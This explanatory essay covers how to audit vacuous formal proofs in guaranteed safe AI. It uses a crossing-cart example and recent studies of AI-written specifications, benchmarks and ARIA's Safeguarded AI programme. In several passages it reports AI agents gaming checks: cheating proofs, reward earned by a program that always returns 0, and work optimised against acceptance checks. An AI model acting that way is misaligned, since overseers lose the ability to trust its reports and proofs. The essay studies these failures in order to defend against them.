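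Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026), in *TLA-Verus*, found a similar problem in models of whole systems. They translated descriptions of distributed software, such as databases, into Verus, each with one property to prove. They discarded a translation as trivial if Verus accepted it with an empty proof. A program that followed fixed rules produced 6,070 translations, of which 145 (2.4%) were trivial or vacuous. AI agents produced 13,608 that they judged provable, of which 1,235 (9.1%) were trivial or vacuous. The agents also translated many systems that the fixed rules could not handle, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to them.

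An AI can also write a detailed specification that is wrong because it describes the program instead of the requirement. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* with 1,403 C programs, 903 of them incorrect. They gave language models each program and its requirement in English, without saying whether the program was correct. Some incorrect programs met the resulting specifications because the specifications were too weak, and others because the specifications included the program's mistake.

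For the crossing example, an AI that has seen the reckless policy might write the specification "the cart goes at the first look". This specification has nothing to do with safety, but it is not vacuous, because the reckless policy meets it and the careful policy may not. The researchers tried making the AI work out what the program should do before it saw the code, along with repeated revision, but this did not fully solve the problem.

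### The opaque-goal check

*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a vacuity check for mathematical theorems. Mei and Douglas are using AI agents to translate the reference work *Digital Library of Mathematical Functions* into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Lean ensures that each proof is valid, but not that the translated theorem means the same as the original.

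One way to check a finished proof is to replace the theorem's conclusion with an opaque symbol that has no known properties in Lean, then compile the proof again. If it still compiles, the proof would work for any conclusion, most likely because the theorem's assumptions contradict one another.

We can try this check on the four-line argument from the section on contradictory assumptions, which derived "the reckless policy never does harm" from the assumptions P and ¬P. If we replace the conclusion with an unknown statement X, line 3 becomes "P or X" and line 4 becomes "X". Both steps are still valid, so the check flags the proof. A non-vacuous proof that the careful policy never does harm uses facts about the cart and the crossing. None of these facts involves X, so the proof no longer compiles when X replaces its conclusion.

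Unlike a smoke test, the opaque-goal check reuses an existing proof, so it needs no search and takes almost no compute. But it only detects a contradiction that the proof uses. For example, if the assumptions are P, ¬P and Q, and the proof of Q cites only the third assumption, replacing Q in the conclusion breaks the proof, so the check misses the contradiction between P and ¬P. The two methods therefore work well together.

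### The Fresnel zeros

The opaque-goal check grew out of a mistake in the translated library. One entry concerns the zeros of the Fresnel integral C(z), which are the complex numbers z for which C(z) = 0. Infinitely many zeros lie in the first quadrant, where the real and imaginary parts are both positive. The library lists them in order of increasing absolute value. The Lean version made two slightly different assumptions about the list z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on:

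- The list contains every zero in the first quadrant.
- The real parts of the zeros strictly increase along the list.

These assumptions contradict each other, for the following reasons:

1. Zeros far along the list lie very close to the real axis, so their imaginary parts approach 0.
2. The function has a mirror symmetry, so swapping the real and imaginary parts of a zero gives another zero in the first quadrant.
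3. Some zeros therefore have real parts as close to 0 as we like.
4. But if the real parts increase along a list of every zero, no zero can have a smaller real part than z₀.

Lean accepted the proof, and a language-model judge that compared the theorem with the original entry passed the translation as faithful. Of the methods that Mei and Douglas tested, only the vacuity check flagged the problem. This case is a good illustration of what the check can do, but it isn't independent evidence of how well the check works, because Mei and Douglas developed the check after a review of this proof had revealed the contradiction.

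### Accepted errors and false alarms

Mei and Douglas combine the vacuity check with a semantic check and a numerical check. In the semantic check, one language model compares the Lean statement directly with the original. Another translates the Lean statement back into English, without seeing any comments in the code, and a judge compares this translation with the original too. The numerical check calculates both sides of an equation at sample points. The statement fails if any of the three checks finds a problem.

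They compared this combination with single language models used as judges and with two specialised tools. LeanScorer uses a language model to assess each component of a statement, and FormalAlign is a model trained to recognise faithful translations. The first percentage in each cell below is the accepted-error rate, the share of accepted statements that are labelled incorrect. The second is the share of statements labelled correct that the method flagged.

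| Method | Special functions | Graduate problems | Undergraduate problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined checks | 4.8% / 45.1% | 1.9% / 38.4% | 9.2% / 14.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% / 17.6% | 4.4% / 11.4% | 14.8% / 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.0% / 12.1% | 9.2% / 3.3% | 21.4% / 0.6% |
| LeanScorer | 10.8% / 54.4% | 4.0% / 31.4% | 12.6% / 27.6% |
| FormalAlign | 42.1% / 75.8% | 35.3% / 63.3% | 80.0% / 97.5% |

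The combination has the lowest accepted-error rate in every column. This is expected, since it accepts a statement only if neither GPT-5.5 as a judge nor any of the other checks finds a problem. It also raises more false alarms. On the special functions, it accepted 23 fewer incorrect statements than GPT-5.5 alone but flagged 50 more correct ones.

Some of the labels are also wrong. Experts reviewed the flagged graduate problems that the dataset labelled correct and found 61 real defects and 35 false alarms, so the 38.4% figure understates performance. The result for special functions probably overstates it, because the numerical or vacuity check had originally found 76 of the 289 incorrect statements in that set.

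The table gives little evidence about the opaque-goal check, which could not run on the graduate and undergraduate problems because they came without proofs. The vacuity check could only test whether Lean's simplest proof methods were enough, and on the graduate problems it gave 23 warnings, 10 of them false alarms. The numerical check did much better, flagging 41 graduate problems that the dataset labelled correct, all of which had real defects.

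One of these was a faithful translation of a false theorem. According to the original theorem, a certain error in approximating a function is at most C|z|^(m+1) for some constant C. For e^z with m = 1, the error is |z|, so the theorem requires |z| ≤ C|z|², which no constant C satisfies for every small z. The language-model judges accepted the statement because it matched its source.

### Audits of benchmarks

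Benchmarks for AI-written proofs contain the same kinds of mistake, and a model trained or tested on them may learn to produce more. For the undergraduate problems, which come from a benchmark called ProofNet, Mei and Douglas used labels from *Ground False*, a 2026 audit of formal mathematics benchmarks by An and colleagues. The labels cover 367 statements in Lean:

| Relation to the original problem | Statements |
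|---|---|
| Faithful | 163 |
| Stronger | 75 |
| Weaker | 55 |
| Neither stronger nor weaker, but different | 64 |
| Original ambiguous or wrong | 10 |

Fewer than half of the statements are faithful. The 55 weaker ones matter most here, because a valid proof of one shows less than the problem requires. Mei and Douglas also found defects in two of the 163 statements that the audit had labelled faithful.

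The reference contracts in VerusEval had problems too. Wang and colleagues used automatic signals to select 61 of the 762 for review, and found likely defects in 36. Of these, 20 lacked a guarantee and six were vacuous. A vacuous reference makes the comparison check unreliable, because an equally vacuous contract from an AI will match it. The reference for one function, which finds the smallest number in an array, did not require the result to be in the array. All 11 of the accepted AI-written contracts for this function did require it, which helped the researchers notice the omission.

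*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which AI agents write and verify whole collections of code in Lean and can report such errors. An agent that cannot meet a specification may submit a proof that no program could. It may also prove that several specifications conflict, even if a program could meet each of them separately. While the researchers were preparing the benchmark, these proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. The method finds specifications that are too strict but not those that are too weak, since nobody can prove that a weak specification is impossible to meet.

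Benchmarks now also screen for proofs that assume what they should prove. Verification languages let programmers declare some facts without proof, usually for good reasons such as describing hardware, but an agent can misuse this to make its task trivial. Vero's grader copies only the agent's permitted contributions into a fresh version of the task, then searches them for untrusted assumptions and other shortcuts. When the strongest agent wrote both the code and the proofs, it had no accepted proof for about 13% of the specifications. Of its failures, 14% were rejections for cheating. Strelbytska and colleagues go further by running the agent that writes the proof, the agent that reviews it and the program that accepts it under separate user accounts, so that the proof-writing agent cannot approve its own work.

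### Mechanical checks and language-model judges

A mechanical check can prove that assumptions contradict one another, but it can't determine whether a specification matches what somebody wanted. A language-model judge can check for both problems, but less reliably.

The two kinds of check often miss different errors. Mei and Douglas planted impossible assumptions in 20 theorems. GPT-5.5 flagged all 20 and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 19, while the vacuity check found none, probably because the altered theorems had no finished proofs for it to examine. The judges missed the Fresnel contradiction, which depends on a fact about the function that the theorem doesn't state. They are therefore better at detecting assumptions that look wrong than at working out that plausible ones conflict.

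How people use a judge also affects its accuracy. When GPT-5.5 judged the special functions in batches of 16 instead of one at a time, its accepted-error rate rose from 15.7% to 22.2%.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EXVERUS*, wanted to test their proof-repair tool on programs that an AI had translated from Dafny to Verus. Many of the programs were trivial to verify because their preconditions or postconditions were always true. To filter these out, the researchers asked a language model five times whether each program was trivial, varying the wording slightly, and followed the majority. This left 67 tasks. Voting reduces random mistakes, but if the model consistently overlooks a certain kind of vacuity, all five votes will be wrong. Verus could have tested mechanically for conditions that are always true, leaving the model to look for subtler problems.

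A judge can also check an agent's claims about its own task. In one run by Strelbytska and colleagues, an agent claimed that a property was false and so couldn't be proved. A second agent, instructed to challenge such claims, rejected the argument, and the first agent then proved the property.

If a mechanical check and a judge must both approve, adding the judge cannot increase the number of bad proofs that get through. *Bounded Loops* proves this for agent software and points out that it holds however bad the judge is. An agent that persuades the judge still has to pass the mechanical check. The only harm the judge can do is reject good work. This guarantee doesn't apply if the judge can overrule the mechanical check, or if developers drop the mechanical check because they trust the judge.

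### When the author can optimise against the check

A check that finds honest mistakes may stop working once the author can learn from its results. Suppose an AI writes a world model for the crossing and loses its reward if a vacuity check flags the proof. The AI can no longer earn the reward with the empty-crossing model, but it can with a model in which people appear only at the first look, if the policy is careful at that look. This model is almost as unrealistic, and the AI can arrive at it without intending to deceive, because it is a small change from the one that failed.

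*Bounded Loops* measured a similar effect in agent software. Its test method found 47 defective acceptance checks in a catalogue of agent tasks, all in code that had already passed review. One check was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations that resembled those in its reference list. If an agent invented a case from a law report series missing from that list, the check never examined it.

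After repairing the checks, the developers tested them on 209 pieces of work they had deliberately ruined. The checks accepted none of them, which normally suggests a true error rate of at most 1.8%. But when the developers ruined the work in new ways and left the checks unchanged, the checks accepted 23.3%. The first result was so good because the developers had used the same kinds of damage to guide the repairs. An AI in training would get feedback from such checks far more often than a team of developers does.

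A warning from a sound mechanical check is still valid when the AI has optimised its work to pass that check, because the check has proved a contradiction. But a clean result is then weaker evidence. The person who commissions the proof can reduce this problem by keeping some checks secret from the AI and using them only for the final decision. If a failed result goes back to the AI as feedback, the next version needs a new check.

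It also helps to choose the checks before the AI begins. For the crossing, the modeller could write down that a person must be able to appear at each of the five looks, and that the reckless and worst-case policies must fail. The AI could still pass these checks with a poor model, but it could no longer choose an easy example run to show that its model is realistic.

An optimiser may also sacrifice anything the specification doesn't mention. In five cases in Vero, agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one of their own. The new programs behaved correctly, and the agents proved all 250 of the specifications for them, compared with 201 for the original algorithms. But the new programs were less efficient, which the specifications allowed.

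Finally, the author may control the information that a check relies on, which *Bounded Loops* calls self-attestation. In its example, a test was supposed to establish a platform's installation policy but checked a stand-in instead of the platform itself. The ruined work could not expose this kind of fault, because the fault lay in the software that read the work. In a later audit, AI agents that had not written the code found three such checks.

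## Audit a guaranteed safe AI claim from start to finish

Each check described so far misses some faults, so an auditor of a guaranteed safe AI claim needs to run several of them in a sensible order. The audit can also build on the safeguards included in the proposals for guaranteed safe AI.

### What the proposals offer against weak models

The main safeguard is human review. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposes a "gatekeeper", an AI system that keeps an autonomous agent within agreed safety limits. AI models help experts write the world model and the specification in small changes. People review each change and can also read sample runs.

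A sample run resembles an interesting witness, but a random sample may contain no danger. In the understated model, there is a 99% chance that none of 100 random runs of the careful policy contains a pedestrian, so the reviewer would have to ask for a run with one.

Dalrymple and colleagues place world models on a scale. At level 2, the world model is a learned collection of possible models, which people can test by checking that it gives enough weight to certain models, such as those in the scientific literature. This test could expose a collection in which crossings are always empty. At level 3, experts audit the whole model. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics, but those laws alone don't determine the starting conditions, such as how many people are near a crossing.

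The same paper ranks verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check). The ranking doesn't account for vacuity. In the empty-crossing model, the proof that the worst-case policy is safe reaches level 10 because it needs only one sentence, "nobody is ever there".

Another safeguard is to monitor the system while it runs. If observations contradict the world model, a backup takes over and brings the system to a safe state. At the crossing, the monitor could reject the empty-crossing model as soon as the sensor showed a person. The understated model is harder to reject because it allows people but makes them rare, so the reckless cart may hit someone before the monitor has seen enough people to reject the model.

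Dalrymple's example specification requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the AI system harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This excludes harm that would have happened anyway, but it creates a new way to pass vacuously. If the world model wrongly assumes that another car always hits anyone on the crossing, nobody there would have been unharmed, so even the worst-case policy passes.

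The definition of harm that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest has a similar weakness. It gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and an outcome can count as harm only if its utility is below a default value in the model. If the modeller sets the default to 0, no outcome can count as harm.

Dalrymple also gives a general form for guarantees, which limits the probability of B given A for every case in some set. The guarantee holds trivially if the set is empty, and the probability is undefined if A never happens. An auditor should therefore ask for an example from the set and for the probability of A.

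*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) points out that no system can prove a mathematical falsehood, however intelligent it is. An intelligent system can still prove a vacuous truth, though. The paper also proposes building systems from simple hardware components, each with its own proof and a way to reveal tampering. This could expose a policy that disables its own sensor, if somebody acts on the alarm.

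Bengio and colleagues guard against a wrong world model by relying on the most cautious theory that is still plausible. They point out that an agent might find unusual states in which harm occurs but is not recorded. We could then infer little about real harm from a bound on recorded harm.

### Where the programmes stand in late 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, is putting £59 million into Safeguarded AI, the programme that Dalrymple's document launched. The programme originally aimed to show that a gatekeeper could safely manage a system such as an electricity grid. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine UK teams were to develop methods for quantitative safety guarantees.

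The plan has since changed considerably. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) explains that the agency stopped selecting a team for its machine-learning strand because general AI models were improving so quickly that many of the capabilities it needed would probably arrive anyway. ARIA also dropped its second call for projects on physical systems, but existing projects will run to completion.

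The programme's new director, Ammann, set out the current plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, saying that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and other formal work, and it is due to end in late 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main web page, eight cybersecurity projects are sharing £22 million as of December 2026. The theory strand also continues, with 15 of the 22 projects in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, its project list, marked as active.

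The move to cybersecurity changes which vacuous passes are likely. A proof about a network protocol doesn't need an estimate of how often pedestrians appear, but its specification can still be too easy to meet. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for these projects, includes several sketches of specifications. One concerns SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to servers remotely. The server must handle each input according to the standard or reject it, and it may open a session only after a valid login. A server that rejects every input meets both requirements. Another sketch requires a proof checker to accept only valid proofs, and a checker that accepts nothing meets that requirement too.

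These are only outlines, and ARIA wants working products, so somebody would soon notice a server that lets nobody log in. Using the verifier to check that at least one login can succeed would reveal the problem earlier.

The call also acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete and that a threat model may omit real attacks, and it asks applicants how they will ensure that they prove the claim that matters. An independent red team attacks each system for one week in every eight-week cycle. This safeguard is valuable because the team can find dangers that the model leaves out. But the attacks don't show whether the proof contributed anything, because well-written software can survive them even if its proof is vacuous.

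In the November 2025 interview, Dalrymple argued that AI systems would find it much harder to cheat a trusted proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof covers every case. But a proof establishes only what the specification requires. For example, Tan's language model earned its reward with a program that always returned 0.

None of these documents mentions a vacuity check, so the audit below is a proposal to borrow one from model checking, not something the programmes already require.

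### The audit in order

| Step | Input | Stop if | Who should run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Consistency | World model and assumptions, without the specification | No run exists, or a danger on a list written in advance never appears | The modeller, after every change |
| 2. Specification parts | Policy, world model and specification, with all definitions written out | A part makes no difference and nobody can explain why | The specification's authors, with a domain expert to read the witnesses |
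| 3. Removal of the policy | World model with the most permissive policy | The requirement still holds and nobody can identify a real safeguard that explains it | An independent auditor |
| 4. Proof coverage | The proof and a list of mutations | The proof doesn't use the precaution it is meant to verify, or it uses an assumption that lacks evidence | The developer, with an auditor repeating a sample |
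| 5. Probability comparison | Each world model and a reference policy chosen in advance | The reference policy also meets the limit | An independent auditor |
| 6. Assumption-breaking | Policy and world model, without outside faults | The policy makes one of its own assumptions false | A red team |

After fixing a fault, the modeller should go back to step 1, because the repair may introduce a contradiction.

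The consistency check comes first because contradictory assumptions make every later result meaningless. It takes only one solver query for each danger on the list. In a world model with many authors, two changes that are harmless separately may conflict, so the queries should run whenever somebody merges changes. Ammann describes a database that accepts a theorem only with a proof. If the assumptions in such a database contradict one another, any statement about the model can be proved, and the database will accept it.

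Step 2 may need one extra verification for each of the smallest parts of the specification. If the main proof takes a week and the specification has 20 such parts, checking them one by one could take 20 weeks. A model checker that checks all the altered versions in a single pass avoids most of this extra time.

The removal test is usually faster than the main proof, so the auditor can run it first. A gatekeeper needs the same two tests as the gate at the crossing. The requirement should still hold when only the agent is removed, and it should fail when the agent and the gatekeeper are both removed.

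Checking coverage takes more work, especially if the auditor tests each mutation separately, but it also produces a list of the assumptions behind the quantities used in the proof. The proposals need this list because Dalrymple wants the run-time monitor to watch those quantities.

One of ARIA's sketches shows why the auditor should compare this list with the claim. The project would prove that every output of an AI system passes through a series of filters before it reaches anyone. The proof would still succeed if a mutation replaced each filter with one that approves everything. ARIA's call states this limit, but a safety report that described the outputs themselves as verified would be misleading.

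For step 5, the auditor needs a reference policy. Dalrymple wanted to test gatekeepers in areas that already have some kind of controller, so a good choice would be an existing controller with its safety precautions removed. The "do nothing" policy in the example specification is a poor choice because doing nothing is usually safe, so it doesn't test whether the world model can detect recklessness.

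Step 6 requires a proof for each assumption that the policy might influence. A red team is well suited to this step because its members are used to looking for ways to win without following the spirit of the rules. In ARIA's eight-week cycle, the developers could complete steps 1 to 4 during the six weeks of building, and the red team could do step 6 in the week assigned to it.

### The audit applied to the crossing

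The table shows the result of each step for ten versions of the crossing example. A dash means no warning. Each version uses the careful policy unless its row lists a different one. Steps 1 to 4 and 6 use yes-or-no requirements, and step 5 uses a limit of 0.001.

| Fault | 1. Consistency | 2. Parts | 3. Removal | 4. Coverage | 5. Probability | 6. Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | – | – | – | – | – | – |
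| Crossing always clear, but a person at look 3 | No runs | All parts idle | Still safe | Policy unused | No result | – |
| Empty-crossing model | No person | "Go" idle | Still safe | Policy unused | Maximum 0 | – |
| People only at the first look | No person at looks 2–5 | – | – | Four Wait lines unused | – | – |
| Harm defined as Go and Wait at once | – | "Go" idle | Still safe | Policy unused | Maximum 0 | – |
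| Ringing a bell counts as waiting (reckless policy with a bell) | – | "Wait" idle | – | Choice of Go or Wait unused | – | – |
| Understated model | – | – | – | – | Maximum 0.0005 | – |
| Gate that the real crossing lacks | – | – | Still safe | Policy unused | Maximum 0 | – |
| Impatient policy | – | "Go" idle | – | Disable needed | – | Breaks sensor |
| Impatient policy that waits once | – | – | – | Disable needed | – | Breaks sensor |

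Only the probability comparison detects the understated model. The removal test and the mutations would also give a warning if the auditor ran them against the numerical limit, but they would then be versions of the same comparison.

The last two rows use the specification that the cart does no harm as long as its sensor works. The vacuity check missed the impatient policy when "harm" was a single symbol. When "harm" is written out as "person and go", the check reports that "go" makes no difference. This is because the policy disables the sensor whenever the cart meets a person, so no run with a working sensor includes a person.

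Another policy waits if a person is there at the first look and disables the sensor only if somebody is there at the second look too. This policy doesn't trigger the warning, because some runs now contain both a person and a working sensor, so every part of the specification matters. Coverage hints at the problem because the proof needs the Disable action, but only step 6 gives an actual warning. Without outside faults, this policy does harm with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so it would meet even a limit of 0.001 on all harm.

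Steps 4, 5 and 6 together find every fault in the table. The first three are still worth running because they take less effort and usually identify the problem more precisely. With the contradictory assumptions, for example, the coverage check shows that the proof doesn't use the policy, which might lead an engineer to look for a fault in the policy. The consistency check shows the actual problem, which is that the model has no runs.

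The choice of queries also matters. Because the auditor asks about each look separately, step 1 catches the model in which people appear only at the first look. A single request for a run with a person in it would have succeeded on that model and missed the problem.

### Large and learned world models

These checks are easy for the crossing because it has only a few states. A model with 20 yes-or-no variables can have about a million states, and one with 40 about a trillion. Delgrange considers exhaustive exploration impractical for open-ended settings. Solvers and decision diagrams can often avoid listing every state, but they are not guaranteed to do so for a model of a city or an economy.

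A learned simulator always produces some next state, so step 1 can't find a contradiction, and it has no list of assumptions to inspect. The auditor can only generate runs and look for each danger. To have a 95% chance of seeing an event of probability p at least once, the auditor needs about 3/p independent attempts. For a person in the understated model, that is about 30,000 attempts. Seeing a danger once proves that the simulator can produce it, but the auditor can't rule it out this way, however many attempts fail.

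Step 2 still works if the specification is a logical formula, but the formula may not show what its symbols mean. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications in which neural networks define concepts such as harm. The auditor cannot write out such a definition, so a symbol defined by a network that never recognises harm would look like any other. The best available test is to run the network on cases that people have already judged harmful.

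For the removal test and the probability comparison, the auditor can train an adversary to cause as much harm as possible inside the simulator. The harm it achieves is a lower estimate of the most harm any policy could cause there. If this exceeds the limit, the simulator doesn't guarantee the specification regardless of policy, as the auditor hopes. Someone should still watch the runs, because the adversary may be exploiting a simulator error rather than a real danger. If the adversary fails, the auditor can't tell whether harm is impossible or just hard to find.

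Coverage probably scales worst. A neural network may have billions of weights, and an auditor learns little from knowing which ones a proof used. It is more informative to make larger mutations, such as replacing the part that detects people with one that always reports a clear crossing. If the guarantee is a statistical estimate, there is no proof to take a core from, so mutation is the only option.

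Step 6 depends on separating outside faults from the effects of the policy, and a learned simulator doesn't label its faults. The auditor can compare how often faults occur under different policies, but this again takes many runs if the faults are rare.

It would therefore help if world models were readable programs. Delgrange suggests that a language model could write them in the input language of a probabilistic model checker, which would make every step of the audit possible for models of moderate size. But Delgrange also suggests using the verifier's results to train the language model, rewarding it for successful proofs and penalizing it for counterexamples. An accurate model of a dangerous crossing produces counterexamples, so this training could teach the language model to leave out the danger. New observations would correct some of these omissions, but probably not those involving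 rare events. A safer reward would also require the reckless policy to fail.

### Systems without a clear policy boundary

The removal test and the assumption-breaking test both require a boundary between the policy and the world. This boundary is hard to draw when an AI agent can write notes for itself, start other agents, or leave programs running after it finishes.

Suppose an agent writes a program that locks the cart whenever a person is on the crossing. If the modeller treats this program as part of the world, the requirement still holds after the agent is gone, so the world alone seems to guarantee safety. But the agent wrote the program and may be able to change it. The auditor should count anything the agent can change as part of the policy, at least for this test.

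One example project in ARIA's call would make the boundary much clearer. The agent would need an explicit permission for each tool, file and network address it uses, and any program or agent it created would have only the permissions passed on to it. The most permissive policy would then allow any sequence of actions within these permissions. The design assumes that an attacker may already control the agent, so the requirement should pass the removal test as long as the permission system stays in place.

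Even this boundary doesn't determine what happens after a permitted message reaches a person. The most permissive chatbot policy can produce any text, so the world model would have to predict how every reader might respond, which no current model can do reliably. It is more realistic to compare the chatbot with a reference policy, such as the same language model before its safety training, because the auditor then needs predictions only for texts that the two systems actually produce. If there is no usable boundary, the auditor should report that steps 3 and 6 were impossible instead of recording a pass.

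### What to publish with the proof

ARIA requires its cybersecurity teams to publish their specifications and proofs, on the grounds that trust depends on other people being able to inspect them. This is a good start, but most readers lack the time or expertise to repeat the audit. A safety report should therefore also include its results. For the careful policy in the full model, they might be:

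- Witnesses: a person is on the crossing at the first look and the cart waits. The crossing is clear at the second look and the cart goes.
- Assumptions used: the sensor is always right, and nobody steps out between a look and the cart's move. The report should give the evidence for each assumption and say whether a monitor checks it.
- Reference policies: the probability of harm is 0 for the careful policy, 0.1 for the reckless policy and 0.40951 for the worst-case policy.
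- Mutations that broke the proof: changing any of the five Wait lines to Go, or letting a person step out after a clear look.

The report should also list the mutations that made no difference, the warnings the auditor dismissed and why, and any checks that nobody could run. If there are several world models, it should give the probabilities for each separately, since an average can hide a model with no people in it.

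Some developers will want to keep their world models private. Ammann discusses ways to let outsiders verify a proof without seeing sensitive information. Such a method could show that the reckless cart meets its specification while hiding that the model contains no pedestrians. So a private proof should come with audit results that outsiders can verify in the same way, or an independent auditor should have full access to the model.

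Some details may be worth withholding, because an attacker could use a list of the mutations that break a proof to choose which parts of the system to target. A developer of security software could give the full list to the auditor and the red team, and publish a summary after fixing the weakest points. The developer should still publish the assumptions, because people who install the system need to know whether those assumptions hold where they plan to use it.

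## What passes every check and is still unsafe

Every step of the audit uses only a world model, a policy, a specification and sometimes a proof. No step involves observing the street itself. A cart can therefore pass the audit and still be dangerous if it can hurt people in a way that the world model leaves out.

### A cart that sheds its load

So far the full model has matched the real crossing exactly. Suppose the real cart carries an unsecured crate. Each time the cart pulls away, the crate slides off with probability 0.02 and injures someone on the pavement. The modeller was thinking about collisions, so the model has no crate.

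The careful policy still passes all six steps, because nothing in the model has changed. These results are correct and are good evidence that the cart won't run anyone over, but the proof is vacuous about crates. The cart pulls away on almost every run, so it injures someone with a probability of about 0.02, 20 times the limit of 0.001.

A cleverer check wouldn't help if it still used only the world model, the policy and the specification. Suppose two streets are identical except that the crate is strapped down on one of them. All three inputs are the same for both streets, so the check must give the same result for both, even though the cart is safe on one and dangerous on the other.

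The checks can't reveal that the crate might fall, because the model doesn't include the crate. If the modeller asks for a run in which it falls, the model checker rejects the query for using an undefined symbol. The removal test allows every action at every look, but each run still ends with the cart crossed, halted or in a collision. Mutation can swap Go for Wait, but the model has no line about a crate to change. The model also has only one Go action, so it doesn't distinguish a gentle start from a jerky one, even if only the jerky one throws the crate off.

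That last omission matters more if an optimiser chooses the policy. Suppose a jerky start saves a second. An optimiser that measures real crossing times and looks for the fastest policy that passes the proof will choose the jerky start, because the specification penalises only collisions.

Once somebody asks about the crate, the modeller can add an end state called "dropped", give every Go a 0.02 chance of leading there, and count it as harm. The careful policy then fails, as it should. If the modeller adds the state but forgets the transitions into it, EF dropped is false, and the consistency check catches the mistake. If the modeller forgets to count the state as harm, the careful policy still passes, so the hazard has to go into both the model and the specification.

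### Verified systems that failed outside their proofs

Verified software shows what this looks like in practice. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They spent more than eight months reading the code, testing it under simulated network and disk faults, and checking whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs:

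| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | A server applied an old update again when the network duplicated a message |
| Specification | 2 | An assertion repeated the condition of the "if" statement around it, so it was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the prover crashed, a build tool reported the program as verified |
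| Verified protocols | 0 | None found |

The checks from earlier sections could have found some of these. A tautology check would flag the assertion. A smoke test would expose the build tool if the prover crashed during the test, because the tool would report "assert false" as verified. Mutation reveals the other specification bug: Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the code that discards duplicate requests, and the program still verified. (Its developers didn't consider this a bug, because as they understood the consistency property they were proving, it doesn't require the system to discard duplicates.)

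The 11 bugs in the connecting code are more like the crate, though some would have been easier to anticipate than others. The server that repeated an old update ran an algorithm designed for a reliable network but sent its messages over UDP, which can lose or duplicate them. An auditor who listed the proof's assumptions could have asked whether the network was reliable. Another server crashed when a recovering server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, because a function generated from verified code ran out of stack memory. The proof didn't account for memory use, so a list of its assumptions might not have included a memory limit.

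Three research prototypes are too few to show how common such bugs are elsewhere, and the search concentrated on source code and specifications. Finding no protocol bugs in the prototypes is still impressive. Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555, although they warn against comparing the totals directly.

A newer study, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), also found errors in the verified part. It describes 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries whose developers use formal verification. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order bug that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs. Cryspen, the company behind the libraries, had written that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software (2026), where Kobeissi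 works, replied by naming three such bugs.

One of the four errors was a wrong constant in a decompression formula. A vacuity check would probably miss this, because the proof may well depend on the constant even though the specification has it wrong. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, and argues that developers should state clearly what their proofs don't cover.

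Proofs by AI systems have the same limits. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attack on lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified. One of its main theorems is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. Another AI agent ran the program about 105 million times on automatically generated inputs and found no memory errors in the program's own code.

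The agent did find a memory error in the runtime that every Lean program relies on. It also found a way to crash lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified. A 156-byte file with a declared content size of several exabytes makes the program request more memory than the computer has.

### The case against proofs about the open world

In these examples, an engineer can at least say where the verified code ends. Sceptics argue that a proof about an AI system's effects on people would have to cover far more of the world, and that nobody can model it well enough.

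Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes several of the critics' arguments. One is that engineers verified the onboard software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed or that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software. Another is that predictions need detailed data about the starting state of the world as well as a good model. The same critic doubts that anyone will prove that a drone can never hurt people, and expects even less from proofs about an AI system that escapes human control.

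Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that a world model only shifts the problem, because its developers still have to convince everyone that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent that time asking directly what could go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, still wants formal verification to be one safety method among several.

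### The replies, tested on the crate

One reply is to choose narrower domains. Ammann accepts that guaranteed safe AI is a poor fit for chatbots, and suggests using it for power grids and supply chains instead. Omohundro takes a similar approach in a comment on Ammann's post. Hatfield-Dodds had said that proving a DNA synthesis machine's output safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answers that the machine would only have to refuse any sequence that isn't on a list approved by a biosafety board. Proving that it does this requires no biology, although the board could still approve a dangerous sequence.

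A cart at a single crossing is already a very narrow domain, and the modeller still forgot the crate. Narrowing the domain would help if it kept people away from the cart, for instance with a fence along the pavement. It also leaves fewer objects to consider. Hatfield-Dodds complains in another comment that advocates talk about closed domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but about advanced AI in general when arguing that it is important. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could add up, especially if they protect infrastructure that a hostile AI might attack.

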